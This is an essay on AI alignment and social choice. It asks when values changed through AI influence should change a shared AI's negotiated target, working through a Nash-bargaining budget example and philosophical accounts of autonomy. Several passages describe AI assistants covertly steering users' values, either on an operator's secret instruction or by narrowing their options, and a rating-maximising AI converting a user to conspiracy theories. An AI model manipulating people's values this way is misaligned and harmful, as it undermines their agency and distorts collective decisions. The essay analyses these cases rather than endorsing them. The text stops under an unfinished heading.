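# When AI changes people's values: which changes should count in revising a shared AI target

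## The decision: when should a changed value change a shared AI's target?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system act in accordance with the values of the people it serves. Where those people want different things, it is also a problem of social choice, the field that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes this point about any algorithm whose decisions affect more than one person. The standard way of aligning frontier models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, largely sidesteps the problem. (In that method people compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer.)

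One response is to let a shared AI's principals, the people or groups whose values it should serve, agree on its aim, which we can call a negotiated target. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend a similar approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They think people are unlikely to agree on a single scale for ranking all outcomes, and that no developer has the incentives to build an AI that impartially maximises everyone's satisfaction. A bargain requires less benevolence because each party only has to gain from it. Tan and colleagues mostly have norms in mind, such as rules for assistants or self-driving cars, but principals could equally bargain over how an AI spends a common fund.

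Any such bargain depends on what the principals value when they make it. But values change, and conversation with an AI can change them. If AI helps change some principals' values after the deal, should the shared target change too?

### From support to weights

A value's weight is how much it counts in setting the negotiated target. One way to picture where weights come from is a moral parliament, an idea Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006 and Newberry and Ord (2021) develop in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They built it for a single person unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and the delegates negotiate, trade votes and then vote. Newberry and Ord favour a rule that gives an option with 40 per cent of the votes a 40 per cent chance of winning, so that a majority cannot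 simply ignore everyone else.

With several principals, values get seats in proportion to the number of people who hold them. A person's confidence in a moral theory is hers to revise, and nobody else loses a seat when she does. But in a parliament of ten people, one member's change of mind reduces another member's influence.

Bargaining theory replaces the imagined negotiation with a formula. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a version of the solution that John Nash proposed in 1950. Each party's gain is its payoff from a possible agreement minus what it would get if talks failed (its disagreement payoff). Each gain is raised to the power of the party's weight, and the chosen agreement is the one for which the product of the results is largest. The formula needs no common unit for comparing the parties' gains, which is an advantage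 when they share no scale of value. For moral uncertainty within one person, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a rival method, though they do not find the case clear-cut.

Now suppose ten principals own one budget and an AI manages it. Six of them want to preserve forests and four want to build housing. Let x be the share of the budget that goes to forests. A forest supporter's payoff is x, a housing supporter's payoff is 1 − x, and if they fail to agree nobody gets anything. Each principal has an equal say, so the Nash solution is the x that maximises

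x⁶(1 − x)⁴.

To find it, take the logarithm, 6 ln x + 4 ln(1 − x), and set its derivative to zero. That gives 6/x = 4/(1 − x), so 6(1 − x) = 4x and x = 0.6. Forests get 60 per cent of the money and housing gets 40 per cent. Counting six separate people gives the same result as counting a single forest bloc with an exponent of six, because the product of six x's is x⁶.

If the payoffs were added instead of multiplied, the sum would be 6x + 4(1 − x), or 4 + 2x, which is largest at x = 1, so the majority would take the whole budget. The result of multiplying also depends on the disagreement payoff being zero. If the housing supporters could count on a payoff of 0.2 without any deal, multiplying would give forests only 0.48, since a party with less to gain from agreement is in a stronger position.

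The even split of influence behind the figure of 0.6 has support from outside bargaining theory. *Fair mixing* (2017) gives each of n people 1/n of the decision power and lets groups pool their shares. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) describes a corresponding guarantee for the Nash rule. If some percentage of people value only certain projects, those projects get at least that percentage of the budget. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) discusses a similar requirement, group fair share, which many other rules also meet. With two causes and no shared supporters, this requirement gives forests at least 0.6 and housing at least 0.4, so forests get exactly 0.6 whichever of those rules the principals adopt.

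Aziz and colleagues also show that under the Nash rule people can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want, though never by more than a factor of two. This matters here because a reported change of values might be a tactic. In the two-cause example, misreporting never helps, so we can treat the principals' reports as sincere. A forest supporter who pretended to favour housing would lower x to 0.5, and one who pretended to like both causes equally would lower it to 5/9.

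### What a change of values does

Four of the six forest supporters come to favour housing. Two principals now favour the forest and eight favour housing, so the product to maximise is x²(1 − x)⁸, and x falls to 0.2.

This is reweighting, which means changing the weights because principals now hold different values. Each principal still controls a tenth of the outcome, but four of them now use that tenth to support housing instead of forests. Funding for forests drops by two thirds for the two people who still care about them, although their own values haven't changed, and the payoff of the four original housing supporters doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Whether the four conversions count therefore concerns all ten principals, not only the four who converted.

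The case for reweighting is fairly plain. If the AI kept spending 60 per cent on forests, which only a fifth of its principals still support, it would be counting four people in favour of something they no longer want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for a single user. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants at the outset and then optimises for that. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them.

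Automatic reweighting has the opposite fault. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises his ratings as they come in will therefore convert him despite the early loss. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change. All eight either risked undesirable influence or were so cautious that in many settings the AI's best option would be to do nothing.

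The ten principals face a version of Bob's problem with more at stake for bystanders. If every conversion counts, each one is worth a tenth of the budget, and anyone who can instruct the assistants the principals talk to has a reason to produce conversions. The AI's record of satisfying the principals would not reveal this. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that judging systems by whether they satisfy expressed preferences cannot separate those that respect people's agency from those that get compliance by shaping what people want.

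### Four ways to the same vote

The four new housing supporters cast identical votes, but they arrived by different routes.

- Open argument: this principal asked an AI assistant for the best case on both sides, checked what it told her, and came down in favour of housing.
- Concealed steering: this principal used an assistant whose operator had secretly instructed it to favour housing. He did not know about the instruction.
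- Shrunken options: this principal's assistant kept presenting forest preservation as unattainable. She gradually lost interest in it and came to care about housing instead.
- Delegated judgement: this principal asked the assistant which of the two matters more and adopted its answers as his own.

Most people will be somewhat inclined to treat these cases differently. Which ones to treat differently, and why, is much less obvious, and the votes don't help us decide.

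Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran into this difficulty with real people. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in sessions of 60 comparisons, with a few cases repeated. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same case changed about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. Some participants also came to rely on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they really thought, in which case an AI should follow the change, or they may have been tired, in which case it arguably should not. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone, and they call for methods that also record people's reasons. The sessions were days apart, so the study reveals little about slow changes of outlook. It does show that a switched answer is poor evidence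 of how, or even whether, a person's values have changed.

Asking people afterwards has limits as well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use of AI assistants, found users who regretted sending messages that an AI had drafted for them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". It found no evidence of comparable harm to users' value judgements. This is only mildly reassuring about delegated judgement, because the study's method depends on users recognising a harm and telling the assistant about it. A person who has adopted an assistant's values wholesale may see nothing to complain about.

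### A changed value or a changed belief?

People often switch sides because they have learned something, without any change in what they care about. Suppose a forest supporter hears that a dam will flood the woodland the budget protects. She votes for housing instead, since money spent on the woodland would be wasted. She still values forests just as much, and if the dam is cancelled she will vote for them again. If she was wrong about the dam, she made a factual mistake.

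Tan and colleagues draw a similar line. An AI can in principle handle changes of belief by serving the preferences a person would have if better informed. This does not help with a genuine change of values, because the later preference may not be better informed than the earlier one in any sense. They write that handling those cases would require separating legitimate from illegitimate value change, a distinction they take from Nora Ammann, and that it is not obvious how to do this.

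In the example, all four principals have changed their values in the full sense, because they would still choose housing if told that a pound would do equal good in either cause. Two of the four routes, though, are hard to tell apart from a change of belief. The principal with the shrunken options heard a factual claim, that preservation is unattainable. If good news about the forests would immediately restore her support, only her belief would have changed. The principal who followed the open argument probably learned facts too, perhaps about families living in cars, and facts can lead a person to care for its own sake about something she had hardly thought about before.

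### What is at issue

One can ask whether the new value is a good one. One can ask whether AI caused the change. And one can ask whether the change came about in a way that disqualifies the new value as a ground for reweighting, whatever its content. A change that fails on this last point is an illegitimate change, and it is the only one of the three questions that bears on the weights here. (What an illegitimate change should then do to those weights is a further problem, with arithmetic of its own.)

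A change in someone's values can be an improvement without being legitimate, or legitimate without being an improvement. If housing matters more than forests, the secret instruction gave the principal it targeted a better value, but the two remaining forest supporters still have a grievance about how they lost his vote. If forests matter more, the principal who heard both sides and checked the claims made a mistake, but it is hard to see why she should lose her say when the original housing supporters make the same mistake and keep theirs. The ten principals struck a bargain because they could not agree on which cause was better, and a rule that counted only conversions to the better cause would need someone to settle that question.

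The example assumes that AI caused all four changes, so causation cannot distinguish them. In practice, causation may also be very hard to establish. Disqualifying every change that AI helped to cause would be too strict, since it would exclude changes in the values of a principal who used an assistant much as she might have used a library. Carroll and colleagues similarly observe that one can keep the mathematics of Bob's case exactly as it is and change the story so that the influence seems desirable. Knowing who influenced whom and how the ratings moved is therefore not enough to decide whether the influence was acceptable.

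Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They point out that people have preferences about how their preferences form, as well as about which ones they end up with. The principal whose assistant had secret instructions might be content to care about housing and still object to how he came to care about it. Whether that objection should decide if the new value counts, and what to do if he has no objection, depends on what makes a value a person's own.

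Philosophers discuss this as a question of autonomy, which means governing oneself by values that are one's own. Authenticity is the part of autonomy that concerns whether a value is truly the person's own, rather than whether she can reason and control herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) covers the main positions. On a structural account, authenticity depends on how a value fits the person's other current attitudes, whatever its origin. Harry Frankfurt, who gave the best-known version, held roughly that a desire is one's own if one wholeheartedly wants to act on it. On a historical account, authenticity depends partly on how the person came to hold the value. One could apply a structural account by interviewing the four today, but a historical account would also require the records of their conversations with the assistants.

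Both can be procedural accounts, which concern how a person forms or endorses a value, not what the value is. Some philosophers think procedure is not enough. They hold that a person who chooses to live under someone else's command is not autonomous, however freely she chose. Critics usually object that this view reserves autonomy for ways of life that a particular moral or political outlook approves of. This objection is serious for a negotiated target, because forest supporters and housing supporters must both be able to accept the test before they know whose converts it will disqualify.

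## The view that present endorsement is enough

The simplest test that forest supporters and housing supporters could both accept in advance is to ask each principal what they value now, check that the answer is settled, and count it. This test favours neither cause, and it treats the four new housing supporters exactly like the four original ones, whose reasons for caring about housing nobody examined. A theory about what makes a value a person's own supports the test, as does a political claim about who may question a person's values.

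### Identifying with a desire

The theory comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so he can understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. The important second-order desires are those in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt calls these second-order volitions.

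He then describes three addicts with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, so when he gives in he acts against his will. The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires should win. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it began to fade. The craving would move him whether he liked it or not, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, because by endorsing the craving he has made it his own.

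Frankfurt adds in a note that if someone else deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, both of them may be fully responsible for his taking the drug. He compares them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. Each is fully responsible for the light going on, though neither is solely responsible.

That essay is about free will and responsibility. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, makes the point about origins more generally. Aristotle thought people were responsible for their characters because they had partly caused them. Frankfurt disagrees, arguing that people make a trait their own by identifying with it, whoever caused it, and that what counts is "our current effort to define and to manage ourselves". Weary resignation is enough for identification, which usually takes no effort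 at all. But a desire that someone refuses to accept has no claim on him, however strong it is. For example, a loving father who finds in himself a sudden urge to kill his son has no reason at all to do it.

If weights follow identification, an urge that a principal disowns should get no weight and a value she accepts should get full weight, wherever it came from. But accepting a desire requires little, since a person can willingly flick away a crumb without caring about it. For Frankfurt, caring about something means wanting to go on wanting it, and feeling it as a lapse if the desire fades. This helps define "settled". A principal with a settled commitment to housing would be sorry to find herself losing interest in it.

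In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), Gerald Dworkin similarly holds that a person is autonomous only when he identifies with the influences that motivate him. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) quotes a later formulation, in which autonomy is the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order ones. Vice explains in *Personal Autonomy* (1999) that Dworkin had whole lives in mind more than single choices, so his theory is a slightly awkward fit for a dispute over one value. Dworkin also put a condition on how the identification comes about, which is a problem for the view that present endorsement is enough.

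### Who gets the last word

The political argument begins with the observation that every value has outside causes. Frankfurt says that nobody designs a life from scratch, and that causes that operate regardless of our wishes might still happen to produce a will in perfect order. Perhaps one of the original housing supporters grew up in an overcrowded flat and another married a builder. If an outside cause were enough to disqualify a value, no principal would have any weight.

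One could reply that only some causes disqualify a change of view. That is reasonable, but someone would then have to search the principals' pasts for those causes, including conversations with AI assistants that are likely to cover illnesses and marriages as well as forests. Only people who had changed their minds would be searched, so the search would in effect penalize changing one's mind. It is also insulting to tell an adult that her considered view may not really be hers and that a panel will decide whether it is.

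Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, helps explain the insult by separating two concerns that are both called autonomy. He calls one sovereignty, which is having the say over what is yours to decide. For example, his daughter, worried about his health, sometimes refuses to pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments are at stake, but if he insists and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, because it is his dinner.

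The other concern is nonalienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments. Suppose two patients refuse a blood transfusion, one because she is a devout Christian Scientist and the other because he is terrified of needles. Overriding either refusal violates sovereignty, but Enoch thinks that forcing the transfusion on her is the more serious wrong. Her faith is part of who she is, whereas the other patient may see his terror as something to overcome. Enoch explains the difference in Frankfurt's terms, saying that she wants to have the desire that leads her to refuse, while the other patient may well not want to have his.

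Respecting a person's sovereignty can conflict with not alienating him from his deep commitments. Enoch imagines a Christian Scientist who gives in to fear of death and asks for a transfusion. Enoch thinks it clear that the doctors should give it to him, against his deep commitments, though he allows that sovereignty may not be the reason. The two concerns also treat hypothetical consent differently. What a patient would have agreed to if conscious can be good evidence about how to avoid alienating him from his commitments, but it cannot replace a decision that was his to make and that he has made. So if a principal's place in the bargain is a matter of sovereignty, we cannot dismiss his vote for housing on the ground that he would still support forests if he had used a different assistant.

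Sovereignty may not stretch this far, because the salt affects one person's dinner, while the four conversions also disadvantage the two remaining forest supporters. A defender can reply that those two benefited from their allies' tenths of the say but never owned them, much as a party does not own its voters. This seems to me the right reply to a complaint about losing support as such, but a weaker reply to someone who doubts that the principal himself moved his tenth.

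Enoch says that his distinctions are not yet political conclusions, and that we may not want the state diagnosing its citizens' deep commitments. The same worry applies to an official, or an AI, that interviews principals about their second-order volitions. The political argument therefore supports taking people at their word, which is a cruder approach than Frankfurt's theory.

### The regress

Gary Watson raised the best-known objection to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975). He points out that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. A principal wants housing, and also wants to be someone who wants housing. Why should that further desire represent what she really wants? If the answer is that she has a third-order desire in favour of it, the same question applies to the third-order desire, and so on without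 end.

Frankfurt anticipated this. In his 1971 essay he wrote that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question remains. Watson thought this arbitrary, since it seems to mean only that the person refuses to go on. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters 2016) traces Frankfurt's later attempts to respond. In 1988 he compared the commitment to checking a sum. You can always check again, but stopping is not arbitrary if your results agree and you have no reason to expect a different one. In 1992 he turned to a state he called satisfaction, in which the person has no tendency to change how things stand in her own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes it as an absence of "restlessness or resistance".

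Satisfaction stops the regress because it is not another desire that needs backing. Peeters objects that it is too weak, and that it fits badly with Frankfurt's own picture of persons as active. AI influence makes the weakness worse, because if the test is only an absence of resistance, people will tend to pass it more easily the more effectively they have been influenced. If an AI steered a principal towards housing clumsily, he might feel uneasy and fail the test, but a thorough attempt would leave him calm and he would pass.

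Watson himself proposed looking at what people judge worthwhile instead of counting orders of desire. He suggests that a person's values are the ends and principles she would describe, calmly and without deceiving herself, as making for a good and defensible life. This is probably closer to how the four converts thought, since they were asking about forests and houses and hardly at all about their own desires. But an assistant can shape people's judgements of worth as easily as their desires, so Watson's proposal does little to solve the problem of influence.

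Philosophers still disagree about whether any theory of this type can be rescued. According to *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation*, Sarah Buss and Peter Railton think the regress is a reason to stop explaining autonomy in terms of endorsement or deliberation. Mitchell-Yellin's *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (2014) defends Watson against Buss.

Defenders of present endorsement may not need to win this argument. Enoch doubts that Frankfurt's decisive commitment stops the regress, but he thinks harmony between a person's desires and her attitudes to them is still a fair guide to how deep a commitment goes. Anyone who relies on sovereignty can ignore the regress, because the right to decide belongs to the whole person, and nobody has to identify one desire with the authority to represent the others.

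### The obedient wife

Colburn describes a case that Marilyn Friedman published in 1986, in which a woman has been brought up to want to obey her husband to an oppressive degree. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also has a strong higher-order desire not to have such disobedient desires. On a theory like Dworkin's, her autonomy lies with the higher-order desire, and she should try to get rid of her reluctance. Friedman thinks she might well be more autonomous if she listened to her reluctance and revised her ideal of obedience.

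The example is awkward because the wife's attitudes have the same structure as the unwilling addict's. Each has a stubborn desire and a higher-order rejection of it. Most of us side with the addict's higher-order desire and against the wife's, but the structure of their present attitudes doesn't explain why. Colburn thinks the difference is where the wife's ideal came from. It looks like the product of brainwashing, or perhaps of having had few other options.

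One reply accepts that deferential people can be autonomous. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, discusses Thomas Hill's fictional example of a wife who is glad and proud to serve her husband and has no rebellious desires that others could support. Dworkin's view counts her as autonomous. Knutzen rejects such views, but he notes in their favour that her deference may be unfortunate without calling for outsiders to intervene, as slavery or brainwashing would. In a negotiated target, intervening would mean refusing to count her stated values, which would give even less say to someone who already defers too much.

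The same reply applies to the wife in Friedman's example. If she were one of the principals and asked for her tenth to go to whatever her ideal of obedience required, an AI that counted her reluctance instead would be deciding for her which attitude was really her own. I think this is a good reason to take her at her word, but it only concerns who should decide. It doesn't answer Friedman's objection to the theory, which is that the wife's endorsement doesn't show that the ideal is her own.

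### Dworkin's extra condition

Dworkin tried to handle such cases by requiring what he called procedural independence. In the passage that Colburn quotes, this means distinguishing influences that subvert people's powers of reflection from those that improve them. His examples of subverting influences include hypnotic suggestion, coercive persuasion and subliminal influence. He said that the line must not be ad hoc, but admitted that he had no general account of where it falls.

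The condition is needed to exclude a hypnotist's victim who feels at peace with his new values, but applying it means asking how the endorsement came about, so present endorsement is no longer enough. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) therefore groups Dworkin with John Christman and Alfred Mele, who set conditions on a value's history, and separates him from Frankfurt. Walsh, in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, also considers the past, along with the present and future, to deal with willing slaves and deferential housewives without restricting what people may value.

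An undefined condition would be especially hard to use in a bargain. Concealed steering looks much like the items on Dworkin's list, and open argument does not. But the list does not settle whether an assistant's influence is subversive when it keeps telling someone that forests are a lost cause, or when its user asks it what to think. Forest supporters would have an interest in finding that these influences were subversive, and housing supporters would have the opposite interest.

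A definition may not be enough, either. Vice argues that people can satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions and still not be autonomous. One of her two main examples is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*. She concludes that the content of a person's values matters too, but the ten principals already disagree about what that content should be.

### What the view implies for the four routes

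Without Dworkin's condition, all four new housing supporters count, provided that their endorsement is settled. One interview would not establish that it is, because, as Watson notes, some desires affect a person's judgement only while they last, and she may regret their influence once she is calm. It would be sensible to ask the principals on more than one day, and when they have not just been talking to the assistant.

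The principal who heard open argument clearly passes the test of present endorsement. The principal whose options shrank also passes, even if she gave up on forests out of resignation, because Frankfurt lets resignation count and the test requires only that she care about housing now.

The principal whose assistant had secret instructions also passes, as long as he is at peace with his new value. A defender can still say that someone ought to tell him about the instructions. If he then disowns the value and goes back to forests, his present endorsement has changed, and the forest share rises from 0.2 to 0.3, with three supporters for forests and seven for housing. If he still prefers housing after being told, his vote stays the same. Enoch offers a comparison with a composer who seems to have made a slip in her score. Correcting it may respect her sovereignty, but cannot do so once she is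 there insisting that it is no slip.

Delegated judgement is the hardest of the four to call settled. In a footnote to the 1971 essay, Frankfurt mentions someone who admires another man so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that man, without knowing what it is. Frankfurt sets the case aside as non-standard. The principal who adopted his assistant's answers may be like this. His support for housing is settled if he would now keep it whatever the assistant said, but not if he would switch back to forests as soon as the assistant did, because then his real commitment is to agreeing with the assistant.

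Defenders of this view accept counting the vote of the man with the rigged assistant partly for the sake of consistency. One of the original housing supporters may have got his views from a dishonest newspaper campaign twenty years ago, and nobody proposes to take away his tenth. A defender can also separate the wrong from the vote. The operator who gave the secret instruction did wrong and should answer for it, but, as with Frankfurt's two switches, his full responsibility does not show that the value belongs to anyone other than the man who now holds it. Discounting that man's vote would punish the person who was deceived. Above all, a defender thinks it worse to tell sincere people that their values are not theirs than to count some values with bad origins. The drawback is that a successful operator keeps the tenth of the budget he was after, and the two remaining forest supporters have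 to accept that.

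## The view that a value's history matters

Anyone who finds that outcome unacceptable has to ask how the man with the rigged assistant came to care about housing, as well as whether he cares about it now. Philosophers who think this matters often argue from imaginary "psychological twins". *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) describes two people with exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities, one of whom acquired them by growing up normally, while brainwashers implanted them in the other against her will. Most people want to say that only the first twin's values are her own, but both twins would give the same answers in an interview about what they value. If one of them has a better claim to her values, the reason must be in their histories.

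In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman argues that implanted values need not conflict with the rest of a person's character. Sufficiently thorough brainwashers could give someone a whole set of values that fit together, and she would go on to build a coherent life around them.

### Would she have resisted?

Christman agrees with Frankfurt that nobody creates their own character from nothing, so a historical account has to separate the influences that disqualify a value from those that don't. His test, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full, has three conditions. A desire is a person's own if

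- she did not resist its development while she was attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
- nothing that inhibits self-reflection produced this lack of resistance; and
- the reflection involved is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The first condition is partly hypothetical because people seldom watch their own values forming. The principal who lost interest in forests probably didn't notice it happening, so we have to consider whether she would have resisted the change if she had. Dworkin lacked a general account of which influences subvert reflection. Christman's condition suggests that they are the ones people would resist if they noticed them.

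The second condition covers someone who notices the influence and doesn't mind it, but only because it has disabled her ability to mind. The condition also helps with the regress that troubled Frankfurt, in which each endorsement needs a further endorsement behind it. Christman asks instead whether something interfered with the person's reflection. This is a question of cause and effect, and the record of a conversation may contain evidence of such interference.

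The third condition requires only that a person's beliefs not contradict each other in obvious ways and that her preferences not run in a circle, so that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Christman doesn't require objectively good reasons for the desire, because that would make her autonomy depend on something other than her own judgement. Leaving out that requirement also keeps the test neutral between forests and housing.

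Failing the test doesn't disqualify a person from having a say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a smoker who can't control her habit may still be an autonomous person in general. Similarly, a principal whose new interest in housing fails the test is still a competent adult with a tenth of the say. The failure only raises doubt about what that tenth should support.

### Why Christman changed the test

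Mele criticised this account in 1993, and Christman's reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), extended the account from desires to values and character traits. Christman also admitted two problems. First, hypothetical tests are unreliable, because what someone would have done can depend on irrelevant accidents. Whether a principal who noticed her interest in forests fading would have resisted might depend on whether she was having a good day. Second, people can object to how they acquired a trait without objecting to the trait. Christman's example is someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates the methods his teacher used. He might well have resisted the lessons, but it would be odd to conclude that his love of playing isn't his own.

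Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, therefore considers how a person would feel about the trait once she knew where it came from. He imagines a revolutionary who has suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured, then discovers that this treatment is the only reason she is still devoted to the cause. If the discovery would make her disown her devotion, her autonomy is in question. The test doesn't call into question the autonomy of someone who thinks her upbringing was too strict but accepts how she turned out.

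Christman gives the fullest version in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), and Quante quotes its conditions in *Autonomous by default* (2012). For a value to be a person's own, she must be competent to form intentions on the basis of it and have a general capacity to reflect on it critically. It must also be true that she would not be alienated from the value if she reflected on it at length, in a variety of conditions, with an adequate description of the history that produced it. Being alienated means feeling and judging that the value has no acceptable place in her life story. Requiring a variety of conditions presumably helps with the problem of good days and bad days.

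This reflection must also be free of distortion. Christman's examples of distorting factors include intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, and an education that leaves little opportunity to raise questions. This condition helps him respond to Friedman's example of the obedient wife. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he doubts that victims of oppression usually meet such conditions. If he is right, one can deny that the wife's ideal is her own without claiming that nobody could autonomously choose obedience.

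Alienation is stronger than regret. An alienated person feels constrained by the trait, as if by an outside force, and wants to be rid of it. Christman prefers this idea to Frankfurt's identification, which he thinks is either too weak or too strong. If identifying with a trait only means admitting that you have it, an addict can identify with his craving without being autonomous. But if it means wholehearted approval, hardly anyone achieves it, because most people have mixed feelings about themselves. A principal who is slightly embarrassed by her new enthusiasm for housing can still count it as her own.

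The revision matters more for the man with the rigged assistant than for the pianist. In the 1991 version, as Mele noted, the rationality condition applies only to past reflection, so what matters is how the man would have reacted while his values were changing. He supported the forest then, and would probably have resisted if he had noticed a secret instruction working on him. In the 2009 version, he reflects as the housing supporter he has become. He may be furious with the operator yet not want to stop caring about housing. Weimer argues that a test like this has trouble distinguishing the psychological twins, because a person's present psychology determines how she would react, and an AI that shaped the value may have shaped the reaction too.

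Alienation can also mislead in the opposite direction. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue while still married to someone else. When Jude reflects on his love, his Christian upbringing leads him to describe it as friendly concern, and he becomes alienated from feelings that are more truly his than his reflections are. Similarly, a lifelong forest campaigner who has honestly come to care about housing might recoil from her new view out of loyalty to old friends.

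Christman accepts that people often misunderstand themselves, citing psychological research showing that they regularly mistake the causes of their own behaviour. But he sees two reasons to let someone speak for her own values. The first is that she knows them best, which may be false. The second is that she is the person entitled to commit herself to them, and stating them in public partly makes them hers. This second reason resembles Enoch's idea of sovereignty, but Christman thinks it belongs to a politics of mutual respect. He thinks that where people are merely bargaining for their own interests, mistakes about what they want do more damage. A negotiated target is a bargain, so the principals can't dismiss such mistakes as easily as citizens might.

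### Values installed overnight

Mele's main objection in 1993 was that a desire's history is only part of what makes it autonomous. He imagines Alice, an addiction researcher who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so that she can experience the effects. She chose to develop the craving, so she passes Christman's original test. Later she realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and judges that she should stop, but by then she can't get rid of the craving. Mele concludes that she no longer has it autonomously. He proposed that a person possesses a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or doesn't rationally judge it best to do so. Christman's later account similarly requires that people be able to change the traits from which they are alienated.

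In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, Mele added a condition about where values come from. As Weimer explains it, a value is not a person's own if two things are true. First, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values rationally. Second, as a result, she is practically unable to shed it. This means that she can't bring about the conditions that would free her from it, and that they aren't going to come about by themselves. (Some writers treat bypassing alone as what makes everyday influence manipulative, but for Mele it is half of a narrower test.)

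Bypassing doesn't count against a value if the person arranged the bypassing herself. It also doesn't count if she has, or once had, other values that would support her identifying with the new one, unless those other values also came from bypassing she never asked for and she couldn't shed them.

This condition fits Mele's stories about engineered minds. In one, a woman has worked hard to become exceptionally kind. Overnight, without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) uses such cases to argue that people in her position are not morally responsible for what they do. His objection also applies when the new values are good. In another story, the manipulators replace the values of Mike, a small boy and a rascal, with kind ones while he sleeps. Mele is strongly disinclined to hold Mike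 morally responsible for the good deed he does afterwards.

Talbert (2009) disagrees about responsibility. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, he discusses Beth, whom manipulators turn into a psychological duplicate of Charles Manson, the cult leader and murderer. Talbert thinks it would be reasonable to blame Beth if she then maliciously injured someone, because blame is a response to ill will, and her ill will is real wherever it came from. He may be right about blame, but his argument doesn't settle how to set the weights. If the man with the rigged assistant became a zealot and slandered the forest supporters, they could fairly resent the slander and still deny that his conversion should reduce their share of the budget.

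Mele requires only that people lack a certain kind of bad history, not that they have a good one. His reason comes from a thought experiment about Athena, a woman who comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them. She has no past, but if such a being is possible, which Mele leaves open, he sees no reason why her values couldn't be her own. On this view, the original housing supporters among the ten principals don't have to document how they came to care about housing, and a principal who has deleted her old conversations is at no disadvantage.

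### Keeping control of a value

Weimer points out that Mele's 1995 condition doesn't exclude Alice's craving, because she chose to develop it and so it didn't bypass anything. Yet Mele himself says that she has lost her autonomy over it.

Excluding every value that a person cannot shed would go much too far. Martin Luther reportedly declared that he could do no other than stand by his views, and a devoted father may be unable to stop caring about his children, yet neither seems to lack autonomy. Mele's 1993 proposal gives the right result for both men, since neither thinks he should give up his values, but the wrong one for another addict, whom Weimer describes. She would have the willpower to quit if she judged that she should, but the craving prevents her from thinking about it rationally, so she never makes that judgement and is as stuck as Alice.

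Weimer's solution draws on the philosopher Richard Arneson, who held that an autonomous person remains disposed to review her plans if unexpected evidence gives her reason to. She may never meet such evidence, but if she does, she must be able to recognise it, think about it rationally and act on her conclusion. Suppose that just before Luther appeared at the Diet of Worms, someone had shown him reliable evidence that a translator had forged the biblical passages on which he based his reforms. If Luther had been unable to take it in, there would be some reason to doubt that his convictions were still under his control.

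This idea is useful in a dispute about AI because it doesn't depend on old records. Someone can show a principal serious evidence against her new view and see whether she can consider it, whatever she then decides. This test checks whether she controls the value now, but it reveals little about how she acquired it.

### Who has to prove what

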